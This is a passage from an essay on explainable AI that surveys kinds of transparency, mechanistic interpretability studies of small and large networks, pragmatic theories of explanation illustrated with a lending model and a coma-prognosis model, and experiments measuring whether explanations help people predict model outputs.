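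| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | Which lines apply the limit, and so which lines to correct |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware | Somebody typed a debt of 21 instead of 12 |

Despite its name, Creel's *functional transparency* requires more than functional understanding. Two programs can produce the same outputs using different algorithms, and a person with functional transparency knows which algorithm a program uses.

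None of the three kinds guarantees another. Telescopes carried by balloons sometimes record corrupted data because cosmic rays flip bits in their electronics, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and got different results because of coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

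Creel also describes how Google researchers generated pictures that an image classifier would label as dumbbells. The pictures had arms attached to the dumbbells, and the researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training data had somebody holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because the pictures revealed a feature of the training data.

Neural networks have especially little functional transparency, because following every unit's response doesn't show which algorithm the network has learned. Creel thinks LIME provides part of the missing transparency by identifying the factors that mattered for one decision. But she adds that the original model never builds the linear formula that LIME produces, so the learned algorithm stays unknown.

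### Testing a mechanism by changing it

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find that algorithm. Researchers look inside a trained network for parts that carry recognizable information. Such a part may be a single unit, but more often it is a pattern of activity across many units, which they call a *feature*. A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that do a particular job. To test a proposed circuit, researchers change the activity of one part while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposal is correct.

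Suppose the lender replaces its program with a small neural network that makes the same decisions. A researcher notices one unit whose activity follows income minus twice the debt, and another that switches on when the debt exceeds 15. She would naturally guess that the first represents the score and the second the debt limit. For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 18, the score is 24 and the network refuses the loan. If the guess is right, switching off only the second unit should make the network approve the loan. Nobody could run this test from outside the network, because lowering the debt to 15 would also raise the score to 30.

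A failed test is harder to interpret, because the guess may be wrong or another part of the network may take over the same function. Successful tests also need careful interpretation, because switching off a unit can put the network in a state that no real application would produce.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Some of the most complete mechanisms that researchers have found are in tiny networks that do *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours and worked out how it did so. It had learned to place the numbers around circles and to combine two positions with a rule from trigonometry:

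$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b)\bigr) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added, and *w* sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers on a circle. The network used several circles with different spacings. When the researchers removed the components for these spacings, performance collapsed, but removing the others did not reduce it.

Networks do not always add this way. Later in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and found that fairly small changes in design led to a different algorithm.

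Adding 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock shows how the two algorithms differ. The *Clock* algorithm turns the hand 9 hours from 12 and then another 5, which brings it to 2. The *Pizza* algorithm marks 9 and 5 on the rim and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them. That point lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which lies in no direction at all. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 apart come close. For each possible answer *c*, a circle with spacing *k* contributes a score of roughly

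$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k (a-b)}{59}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}$$

The second factor is largest when *c* is the right answer, and the first measures how strong the signal is. For numbers 29 apart, the first factor is about 0.03 on a circle with *k* = 1, but almost 1 on a circle with *k* = 2, where the two numbers nearly coincide. A Pizza network can therefore get every sum right by using several circles. A Clock network does not have the first factor.

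A person who sees only the final answers can't tell the two networks apart, because both can be right about all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. Someone who also sees the scores could notice that a Pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Outside evidence can therefore sometimes distinguish mechanisms, but hardly anyone would look for this pattern without already having the Pizza algorithm in mind.

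These early results came from networks built for one simple task, and researchers have since revised the explanation of them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If they are right, two networks can work differently at one level of description and in the same way at another. Other researchers now study models that people use in practice, but no one has an account of those models that is this complete.

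### Swapping a spider for an ant

In one such study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for the unspoken intermediate steps in the computations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They compare these steps with the information that people can consciously access, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

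A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its *activation*, for every piece of text. The researchers measured how a small change to the activation at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that piece of text and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

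Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Combining the result with the model's own way of turning its final activation into words gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. An activation that points strongly in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model produce that word at some point.

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8, and "spider" was prominent in the middle layers although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to 6.

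The "ant" direction might already contain a bit of "6", which would be a less interesting explanation for this result. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap had to happen earlier in the network to work, by about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the animal to get to the number. Over 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

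Another experiment shows why inspecting a model's activations is not enough to tell what it relies on for a task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was prominent in its activations whatever the task. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model's example of a famous author in the passage's language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same replacement. It relied on that representation of the language to name an author, but not to continue the passage.

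The method covers only part of what goes on in the model. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. The directions it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet say what causes a concept to appear among these directions, and they decline to claim that monitoring them would catch every harmful plan. The spider experiment identifies a step in a computation and shows that the step matters, but it does not explain how the model gets from webs to spiders, or from spiders to 8, in the way the trigonometric rule explains how a small network adds.

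### Whether circuits give understanding

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that explainable AI has mostly divided its problem into small pieces and so failed to show how trained systems work as a whole. They want researchers to copy biologists, who coordinate many ways of discovering how an organism's parts work together. They call the goal functional understanding, but they mean a grasp of how a system is organized inside, which is closer to what Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call mechanistic understanding.

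The comparison with biology assumes that networks have parts worth finding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a position paper by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, treats how to divide up a network as a partly philosophical question. The circles in the addition networks are spread across many units, so someone who made the obvious choice of treating each unit as a part and studying it separately could easily miss them.

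Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They hold that an explanation has to fit what happens inside the network as well as its outputs, so the Pizza algorithm is a bad explanation of a Clock network even though it predicts every answer. Their argument depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can broadly understand what networks have learned. The addition networks support this conjecture because they use trigonometry, which people already knew, but they are about the most favorable case one could choose.

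Páez doubts that anyone can give a true account of a network's mechanism. One of his reasons is that many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced a given output. This seems mistaken, because anyone who has the network can read its weights, as researchers who study circuits routinely do, even if the training data don't determine them.

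Even when researchers know all of a network's weights, more than one mechanism may fit them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and circuits that allowed more than one interpretation. All of these passed the kinds of test researchers normally use.

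How much this matters depends on where the rival accounts' predictions differ. If they predict the same result for every intervention, a person who grasps either account can answer the same what-if questions, and it is hard to see what understanding that person lacks. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers can carry it out to test them, as with the lending surrogates that gave different predictions about paying off debt. This is harder when the accounts differ only over interventions nobody has thought of, and a large model could present a great many such cases.

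### An account too long to read

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. On their view, a complete and correct list of a large network's weights and connections, together with the input, would explain why the network classified an image as it did, because the classification follows from the list and the input. Páez replies that their claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, and false if it means a true description that somebody could actually give.

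Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right about explanation, the list might not help anyone understand. A person who checked one multiplication per second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years to work through a single output of a network with 100 billion connections. Creel makes the same point about a computer-assisted proof with thousands of cases. Each step may be clear, but a person who checked them one at a time could die before finishing. Philosophers call an account *surveyable* if a person can take it in and check it.

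This somewhat weakens Khalifa's assumption that people who know an explanation can deduce its consequences. Nobody can deduce anything useful from 100 billion weights by hand. A computer could do it, but only by running the network, which the applicant can already do through the lender's website.

Surveyability doesn't require one person to hold everything in mind at once, though. A road atlas helps people who have never read all of it, because each journey uses only a few pages. A catalogue of a network's circuits could work similarly if most questions depended on only a few circuits. But a reader could miss a relevant entry. Someone who looked up how the lender trades income against debt, and found no mention of the limit, would be no better off than the applicant with the local surrogate.

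*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much a short account leaves out. The researchers tried to prove how accurate some small networks were at picking the largest of several numbers. A proof that relies on a network's mechanism can be much shorter than one that checks every possible input, and they found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. But each part of a network also had small effects that the mechanism did not explain. The researchers had to assume the worst case for these effects, and the resulting errors accumulated from one part to the next and lowered the accuracy they could guarantee.

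## The pragmatic turn: fitting an explanation to a person and a purpose

Any account of a large model short enough to read must leave something out, and how much the omission matters depends on the reader. An engineer who maintains the lender's model needs to know about the debt limit, but the first applicant doesn't unless they borrow more. Pragmatists about explanation therefore judge an explanation by what it enables a particular person to do.

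### Making understanding the goal

In 2019, Páez proposed that explainable AI should aim at understanding instead of explanation. One of his reasons was that true explanations of opaque models are mostly out of reach. His other reasons concern the people who use the models, and they would still apply if true explanations were available.

One reason is that most of these people will never become experts. Physics teachers expect their students to master the best explanations eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. An explanation that only experts can follow may therefore be acceptable in physics but useless in a hospital. Tim Miller and colleagues complained in 2017 that many researchers build explanations for themselves. They wanted these researchers to learn from psychology and philosophy how people ask questions and choose between answers,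 and Páez agrees with them.

His other reason concerns trust. Several authors, including Ribeiro and colleagues, hold that people need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. Páez replies that an explanation is not enough, even for a model with an excellent record. Trusting a prediction means deciding to act on it, and people with the same information can decide differently because their goals, resources and attitudes to risk differ. Two banks might understand a repayment model equally well, but only one might be rich enough to survive a year in which it failed. The other bank's refusal to use the model wouldn't show that it had misunderstood the explanation, and greater trust wouldn't show that an explanation had worked.

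Páez concludes that whether a surrogate is appropriate depends on three conditions:

- It fits the opaque model well enough.
- It comes with enough information about its limits.
- Its intended users can comprehend it.

The first and third conditions often conflict. Páez compares surrogates to a subway map, which distorts distances and the position of tunnels to make the network easy to follow. The map must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. It suits a passenger who has to change trains, but not a crew looking for a leak in a tunnel. The second condition is often easy to meet, since one sentence about the debt limit would be enough for the local surrogate. Páez adds that users also differ in how much time they have, a factor he thinks researchers have neglected entirely.

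In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez measures understanding by how successfully a person uses a system. Successful use can mean answering what-if questions, repairing the system, improving it or profiting from it, so there is no single benchmark. He notes that Wachter and colleagues separate use from understanding, since they want explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand". Páez instead treats successful action as a sign of understanding.

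One success is weak evidence of understanding, however, since an applicant can get the loan by following a single counterfactual explanation. The person also has to succeed at tasks that nobody prepared them for, such as working out what to do if their income falls in the meantime.

### Intelligibility as a skill

Páez takes much of this from de Regt. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt traces his view to a dispute among physicists. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg and others formulated quantum theory in terms of matrices, with no picture of what an atom looks like. Erwin Schrödinger thought nobody could understand atoms without such a picture, and developed wave mechanics as an alternative.

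De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon by using a theory to build a model of it, which they can do only if the theory is *intelligible* to them. One test is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without doing the calculation. Intelligibility therefore depends on a scientist's skills as well as on the theory, and a theory that was unintelligible to Schrödinger could be intelligible to someone more familiar with matrices. Standards of intelligibility also change. As Páez recounts, scientists in the seventeenth century accepted only mechanics in which bodies act by contact, but after Newton's success with gravity, later scientists treated action at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

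The test works well for the lending model. Suppose the first applicant considers borrowing 2 to pay for a course that would raise their income by 3. If they have grasped that each thousand of debt cancels two thousand of income, they can see that the course would lower their score. Someone with the printed list of 5,151 decisions could look up the result but would have no idea what to expect beforehand. This is another reason to think the owner of the list understands less.

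But de Regt restricts his account to scientific understanding, where people have theories to explain phenomena. A refused applicant has no theory of the lender's model. Páez in effect gives the surrogate the role of a theory, which makes Páez's first condition more important. De Regt requires scientific theories to be consistent and to agree with observation, though they need not be true. A surrogate that was only easy to reason with would fail to meet both de Regt's standard and Páez's.

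### Different people, different questions

Carlos Zednik (2021) assigns questions to people according to their roles. Developers need to know how a system works and where to intervene in it. Operators, who run the system, need to know what it does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. The people it makes decisions about need to know why its outputs are appropriate, which depends on the correlations in the world that make those outputs reliable.

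On this scheme, the refused applicant's main question is about the target phenomenon, so they should learn why income and debt predict repayment well. This seems right for an applicant who wants to know whether the rule is reasonable, but wrong for one who wants to know how much debt to pay off.

A person's role may be too coarse a guide to the explanation they need. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, points out that people can ask the same question, "why this decision?", and need different information. Someone from a group that often suffers discrimination may want to know whether bias played a part, and an explanation that would satisfy another applicant could leave this out.

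Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, raise a further objection to starting from what an audience wants: people also disagree about what the audience *should* be able to do. A loan applicant may care only about getting the money, while a regulator insists that applicants be able to challenge the lender. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that somebody can give that audience information that enables it to draw the inferences needed for the purposes at issue. These purposes come from the conversation about whether the system is explainable. For example, Mo can truthfully say that he understands his fridge when all that matters is keeping food fresh. Once it breaks, he can truthfully say that he doesn't understand it and that Jill, who could repair it, does.

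### A model that predicts recovery from coma

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It uses a few clinical details and brain scans, and was right about 88% of patients in a validation set that included people from a second hospital. Doctors had scored eight of the patients who regained consciousness below the level at which a family may legally withdraw life support. The model had correctly predicted recovery for seven of them.

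The model is a linear formula with nine inputs, all meaningful to a neuroscientist, so it is not opaque. Its developers say it has good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson think this is true for some purposes but not others.

Researchers who study consciousness can easily compare the model's correlations with earlier findings, so the model is highly explainable to them. It is less explainable to a hospital that wants to use it without first testing it on its own patients. One important input is activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and long-term meditation can all affect this activity. If they are more common among the hospital's patients, the model may make more mistakes, and neuroscientists don't know enough to say whether it will.

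A doctor who already uses the model has to combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is associated with recovery. Suppose a patient starts with even odds of recovery, the model's prediction multiplies those odds by 4, and a positive test alone would multiply them by 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. But if the enzyme is a by-product of the brain activity that the model already uses, the test may add nothing and the probability stays at 80%. The nine weights don't show which figure is right, so the doctor would have to know where the enzyme comes from.

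This fits the argument in *Explainable AI in healthcare* that many people in healthcare need causal explanations, which current methods often can't provide. But doctors don't always want causal explanations. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that introduced a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors wanted to know which data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't ask what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. Two specially trained nurses monitored the model and turned its outputs into advice for the doctors.

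The following table compares a developer, a doctor and a refused applicant.

| Person | What they need to be able to do | What would help | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the lending model | Find the cause of a wrong decision and predict what a repair will change | An account of the algorithm and the code | "An income of 44 would have been enough" |
| Doctor with a prediction about a coma patient | Decide how far to rely on it, given the other evidence | The patients it was tested on, and how its inputs relate to other tests | The formula's nine weights |
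| Refused applicant | Check the decision for errors, challenge it or plan a new application | The figures the lender used, several counterfactuals, the debt limit and the reasons for the rule | The lender's source code |

These ideas have begun to influence medical practice and newer research. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* reports on a 2026 radiology framework that requires explanations to be technically robust, adapted to their users and suited to the clinical task. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) describes a revised version of explanatory pragmatism that also draws on research into AI literacy. This addition fits Nyrup and Robinson's earlier view that improving people's ability to draw inferences can work better than giving them more information.

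### Satisfaction and convenience

Critics can object that fitting explanations to audiences reduces understanding to satisfaction. In Sullivan's example, Amazon explains its recommendations with phrases such as "because people who bought this product also bought this other one". If the purpose is to sell more, the best explanation is whichever one sells most, whether or not it is faithful to the model. A pragmatist who accepted any purpose would have to call this a good explanation.

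Nyrup and Robinson don't accept every purpose, because they require an explanation to improve the inferences people can draw. They compare manipulative explanations to lies, which work only because listeners generally expect statements to be true. Once the audience and purpose are fixed, whether an explanation helps is a matter of fact. Similarly, 180 centimetres may be tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but neither is a matter of opinion.

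Nyrup and Robinson accept the uncomfortable consequence that astrology could count as a good explanation if the only purpose were to help someone tell a coherent story. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, information about the stars could help relatives who believe in astrology tell a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is hardly ever the only purpose, and that astrology fails as soon as accuracy matters. They also say that offering relatives nothing but a coherent story would arguably be paternalistic, so the real disagreement is about ethics.

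Their reply is consistent, but it treats truth as one purpose among others, so a group could in principle decide to ignore it. Páez is stricter. He rejects purely pragmatic theories of explanation because they lack objectivity, and he requires a surrogate to fit the opaque model whoever the audience is. On his view, the relatives would not understand the prediction, however comforting they found the story. He also judges understanding by performance, so an applicant who is delighted with an explanation but then gives wrong answers about which changes would get them the loan has not understood it. The charge that pragmatists confuse understanding with satisfaction therefore fails against Páez, and against Nyrup and Robinson in all but unusual cases.

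Another objection is that the explainer can choose whichever account is most convenient. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) raise it in *Explanation Hacking* against explanations meant for recourse. They compare the problem to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. The selection misleads even if each analysis is correct. Similarly, a lender might be able to choose between giving advice about retirement savings and giving advice about debt. If it also sold pensions, it would have a reason to choose the advice about retirement savings.

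The lending model shows that this requires little dishonesty. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 18 is over the debt limit, so the lender would refuse them at any income. If the lender would rather not defend this limit in public, it can tell the applicant that a debt of 10 would have been low enough for approval. This is true (40 − 20 = 20), and no smaller reduction in debt would have worked. The applicant gets useful advice but never learns that the limit exists, so they can't challenge it.

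A test of faithfulness would not expose the lender, because the counterfactual is perfectly faithful. Banning counterfactuals would not remove the problem either. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that explanations are almost never unique. The lender could instead use an attribution and choose the baseline that makes its decision look most reasonable.

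Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding rather than recourse. This helps because understanding requires people to be able to answer a range of questions. An applicant who was asked whether an income of 56 would be enough with their present debt couldn't say, which would reveal the omission. But somebody has to think of that question, and a lender that writes its own test can leave it out. Nyrup and Robinson's framework doesn't solve this problem either, since it is deliberately neutral about which purposes matter. It does make the choice of purpose visible, so that a court or a regulator can make that choice instead of the lender.

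### The case for doing without understanding

In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy AI systems that could substantially affect people's lives unless the systems can fully explain their decisions. Several philosophers think this demands too much.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because experience and trials showed the drugs helped. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that proved useless or harmful. London also warned that if hospitals insist on explainable models, they may have to accept less accurate ones, and patients will die as a result. Researchers have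 since questioned whether explainable models have to be less accurate, but his comparison with drugs doesn't depend on that claim.

Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" considers three reasons people want interpretability: to justify a model's outputs, to prevent discrimination, and to deal with conflicts between a model and other sources of evidence. She argues that there are other ways to reach each goal. A lender can support its model's predictions with a record of who repaid, and an auditor can look for discrimination in the training data and in the pattern of decisions. Interpretability is at most one means among several, so nobody should treat it as valuable in itself.

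Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed *computational reliabilism* in 2018 as a theory of when people may believe a computer simulation result they can't explain. Reliabilists in epistemology hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek list several signs that a computer process is reliable: its developers have verified and validated it, its results are robust, experts have contributed their knowledge, and similar methods have a good track record. None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI, adding that a reliable result does not by itself settle what a doctor ought to do.

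Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues similarly say that people can be justified in using a tool that nobody can explain. This seems correct, since a patient can reasonably believe the result of a blood test without knowing any chemistry, and the same could be true of a well-tested model. But the reliabilist case is weaker when people need more than a justified belief that a prediction is probably right.

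### Where a good record is not enough

Páez replies that dataset shift can make a model's record irrelevant. Reliabilists can answer that a hospital should test the model again on its own patients. This takes time and money, and a problem can still go unnoticed in the overall result. Suppose a hospital tests the coma model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 take antidepressants. If the model is correct for 70 of these patients and 810 of the other 900, its accuracy is 88%, the same as in the original study. Only someone who suspected that antidepressants matter would think to check those 100 patients separately.

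The suspicion comes from neuroscience, though, not from an explanation of the model, whose formula is already known. For this model, dataset shift is a reason to seek a better understanding of the brain. If the model were opaque, better explanations of it would help more, because the hospital would first have to discover that it relies on the default mode network.

Explanations can also cause a shift. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when many refused applicants follow the advice they receive. Their behaviour changes the data, and the advice may no longer work once the lender refits its model. For instance, if hundreds of people reduced their recorded debt by borrowing from relatives instead, a low recorded debt would become a worse sign that someone will repay. Good results from before the advice went out would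 not reveal this.

A model's good track record also does little to help people contest a decision. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether they are among the other 5%. Following Krishnan's strategy, a lender might have a human officer reconsider the application from scratch, which requires no explanation of the model. That would give applicants real protection, but one who doesn't know that the lender recorded a debt of 21 instead of 12 won't know which documents to bring.

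In *Putting Explainable AI In Context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) think that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions and appeals to accuracy both have limitations. As a middle way, they propose *institutional explanations*, which show why a system is reliable, appropriate for its task and calibrated to its situation. These are close to what the doctors who used the sepsis model asked for. They would be less useful to the applicant whose debt the lender got wrong, because they concern the system and not the applicant's case.

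Sullivan's main reply concerns values. She compares COMPAS, a program American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending, with an imagined medical model that assesses cancer risk. Suppose both use postcodes, and both correlations are real. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that they qualify for extra screening because people in their area, a former toxic waste site, have more cancer, but a judge can't reasonably refuse someone parole because people in their area are more often arrested. The prisoner would rightly answer that the decision should depend on what they personally would do. Both models could score the same on Durán's indicators, because these measure whether results are likely to be correct, not whether a reason is fair.

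Sullivan also argues that the stakes affect how much a person has to know to count as understanding. In her example, Zoe and Thijs look for an apartment on the same website, which explains its recommendations with the phrase "users like you". Thijs has months to find a place and doesn't belong to a group likely to face bias. Zoe needs a home quickly and has reason to fear that the website filters out certain neighbourhoods because of her nationality. Sullivan says that Zoe has to be able to answer more what-if questions than Thijs to count as understanding her recommendations.

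It may be simpler to say that Zoe and Thijs understand the recommendations equally well, since they can answer the same questions, but that Zoe needs to understand them better. This avoids the odd result that Zoe's understanding would improve if her landlord gave her another six months. Sullivan's practical conclusion still holds. The website could owe Zoe an account of what makes another user "like" her even if its recommendations were equally accurate for her and Thijs.

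## Testing whether people understand a model

If understanding shows in what people can do, as ability accounts hold, an experiment can measure it. To find out whether a fuller explanation helps Zoe, researchers could give it to her and then ask which apartments the website would recommend to somebody else. The hard part is finding questions that people can't answer correctly without understanding the model.

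### Predicting what a model will do

Most experiments measure *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs, with or without an explanation. In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be after a particular change to the input. A forward question about the lender's model might be whether it would approve somebody with an income of 50 and a debt of 13. (It would, because 50 − 26 = 24.) A counterfactual question might be whether the first applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 10.

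A high score on such questions proves little by itself. In the earlier example, the lender approved 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so a person who always predicts approval would be right 60% of the time, and someone with common sense about debt would do better. Experimenters therefore need to know how well people do without explanations. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants already predicted a model's judgments of reviews quite well before seeing any explanations. Without this first measurement, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations for that accuracy.

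The explanation must not give away the answer either. A participant asked to predict the decision on the first applicant already knows it after reading that a score of 14 fell short of 20. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical attribution method that only encodes the model's output. People could use it to predict the output perfectly and still have no idea how the model works.

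Some questions must also be about cases unlike the ones explained. Someone who knows only that the lender refused an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12 can repeat that answer for an income of 39 with the same debt and be right. A question about an income of 60 and a debt of 18 is a much better test, because anyone who applies the formula without the debt limit will get it wrong.

An applicant who has the formula and knows that it stops working above a debt of 15 should answer "cannot tell" when asked about a distant case above that limit. Some experimenters require a prediction every time, so that an explanation that covers only a few cases doesn't get an inflated score. This makes methods easier to compare, but it hides whether people know the limits of what they have understood. It would be better to count "cannot tell" separately, and report both how often people answered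 and how often they were right.

### Early experiments

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe their simulation tests as the first to isolate the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and tested them on two kinds of task. In one, a neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the other, a network predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

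In the forward test, a student studied 16 of the model's decisions and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. The student then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model got half of the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed by judging for themselves whether a review was positive. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes to the input didn't change the model's output, so always repeating the original output didn't help either.

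Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions from students. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised their accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points, from 63%. No other improvement was large enough to rule out chance, even when students received four kinds of explanation together.

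The two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers first by type of data and then by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. About one in 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Every student also answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice problem by assigning each participant to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three image tasks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's outputs and attribution maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of the picture but had nothing to do with the model, in case any map made people pay more attention. The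 table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No maps | Maps unrelated to the model | Best of six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the model relies on the background | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Attribution maps clearly helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows which part of an image a model relies on but not which feature of that part it uses, a problem that Buijsman also pointed out. The feature is obvious when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the model could be using their width or how pointed they are.

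The data fit this suspicion, since maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. But this is a correlation over 18 combinations of method and task, so it is only suggestive. The researchers also measured each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it ranked highest and seeing how far the model's score fell. Faithfulness did not predict which methods helped people.

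In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported four experiments with 3,800 participants, in which a linear formula predicted apartment prices from either two features or eight. Some participants saw the whole model, including its weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices.

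In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, which is unsurprising because they could do the arithmetic. People who could see all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Many of them could not use a complete and true account of a simple model, even though it was short enough to fit on a screen.

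The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. When participants gave their own estimates, those who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In Speith and colleagues' terms, people were better at predicting when they could see the simpler formula's weights, but seeing weights made them worse at assessing.

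In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. People could evidently recognize the mistake, but without the hint they tended to overlook the unusual number of bathrooms among the other details. This supports the view that people who fail a test may still understand the model.

### More recent results

The attribution methods that Colin and colleagues compared also produce maps that differ in appearance and complexity, so the comparison couldn't isolate faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They invented a classifier that sorted curves into two classes according to a pattern in one part of the curve, and showed 200 people the curves with a region highlighted. The highlighted region overlapped with the decisive part by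 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

People predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% than when it was 100%, but reducing it to 55% made no further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

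A faithful explanation is not enough for understanding, and the experiment doesn't settle whether small errors do harm. Its percentages also don't transfer easily to other explanations, because badly placed highlighting is a different kind of error from leaving out a debt limit. The missing limit leaves most predictions correct but makes the rest wrong.

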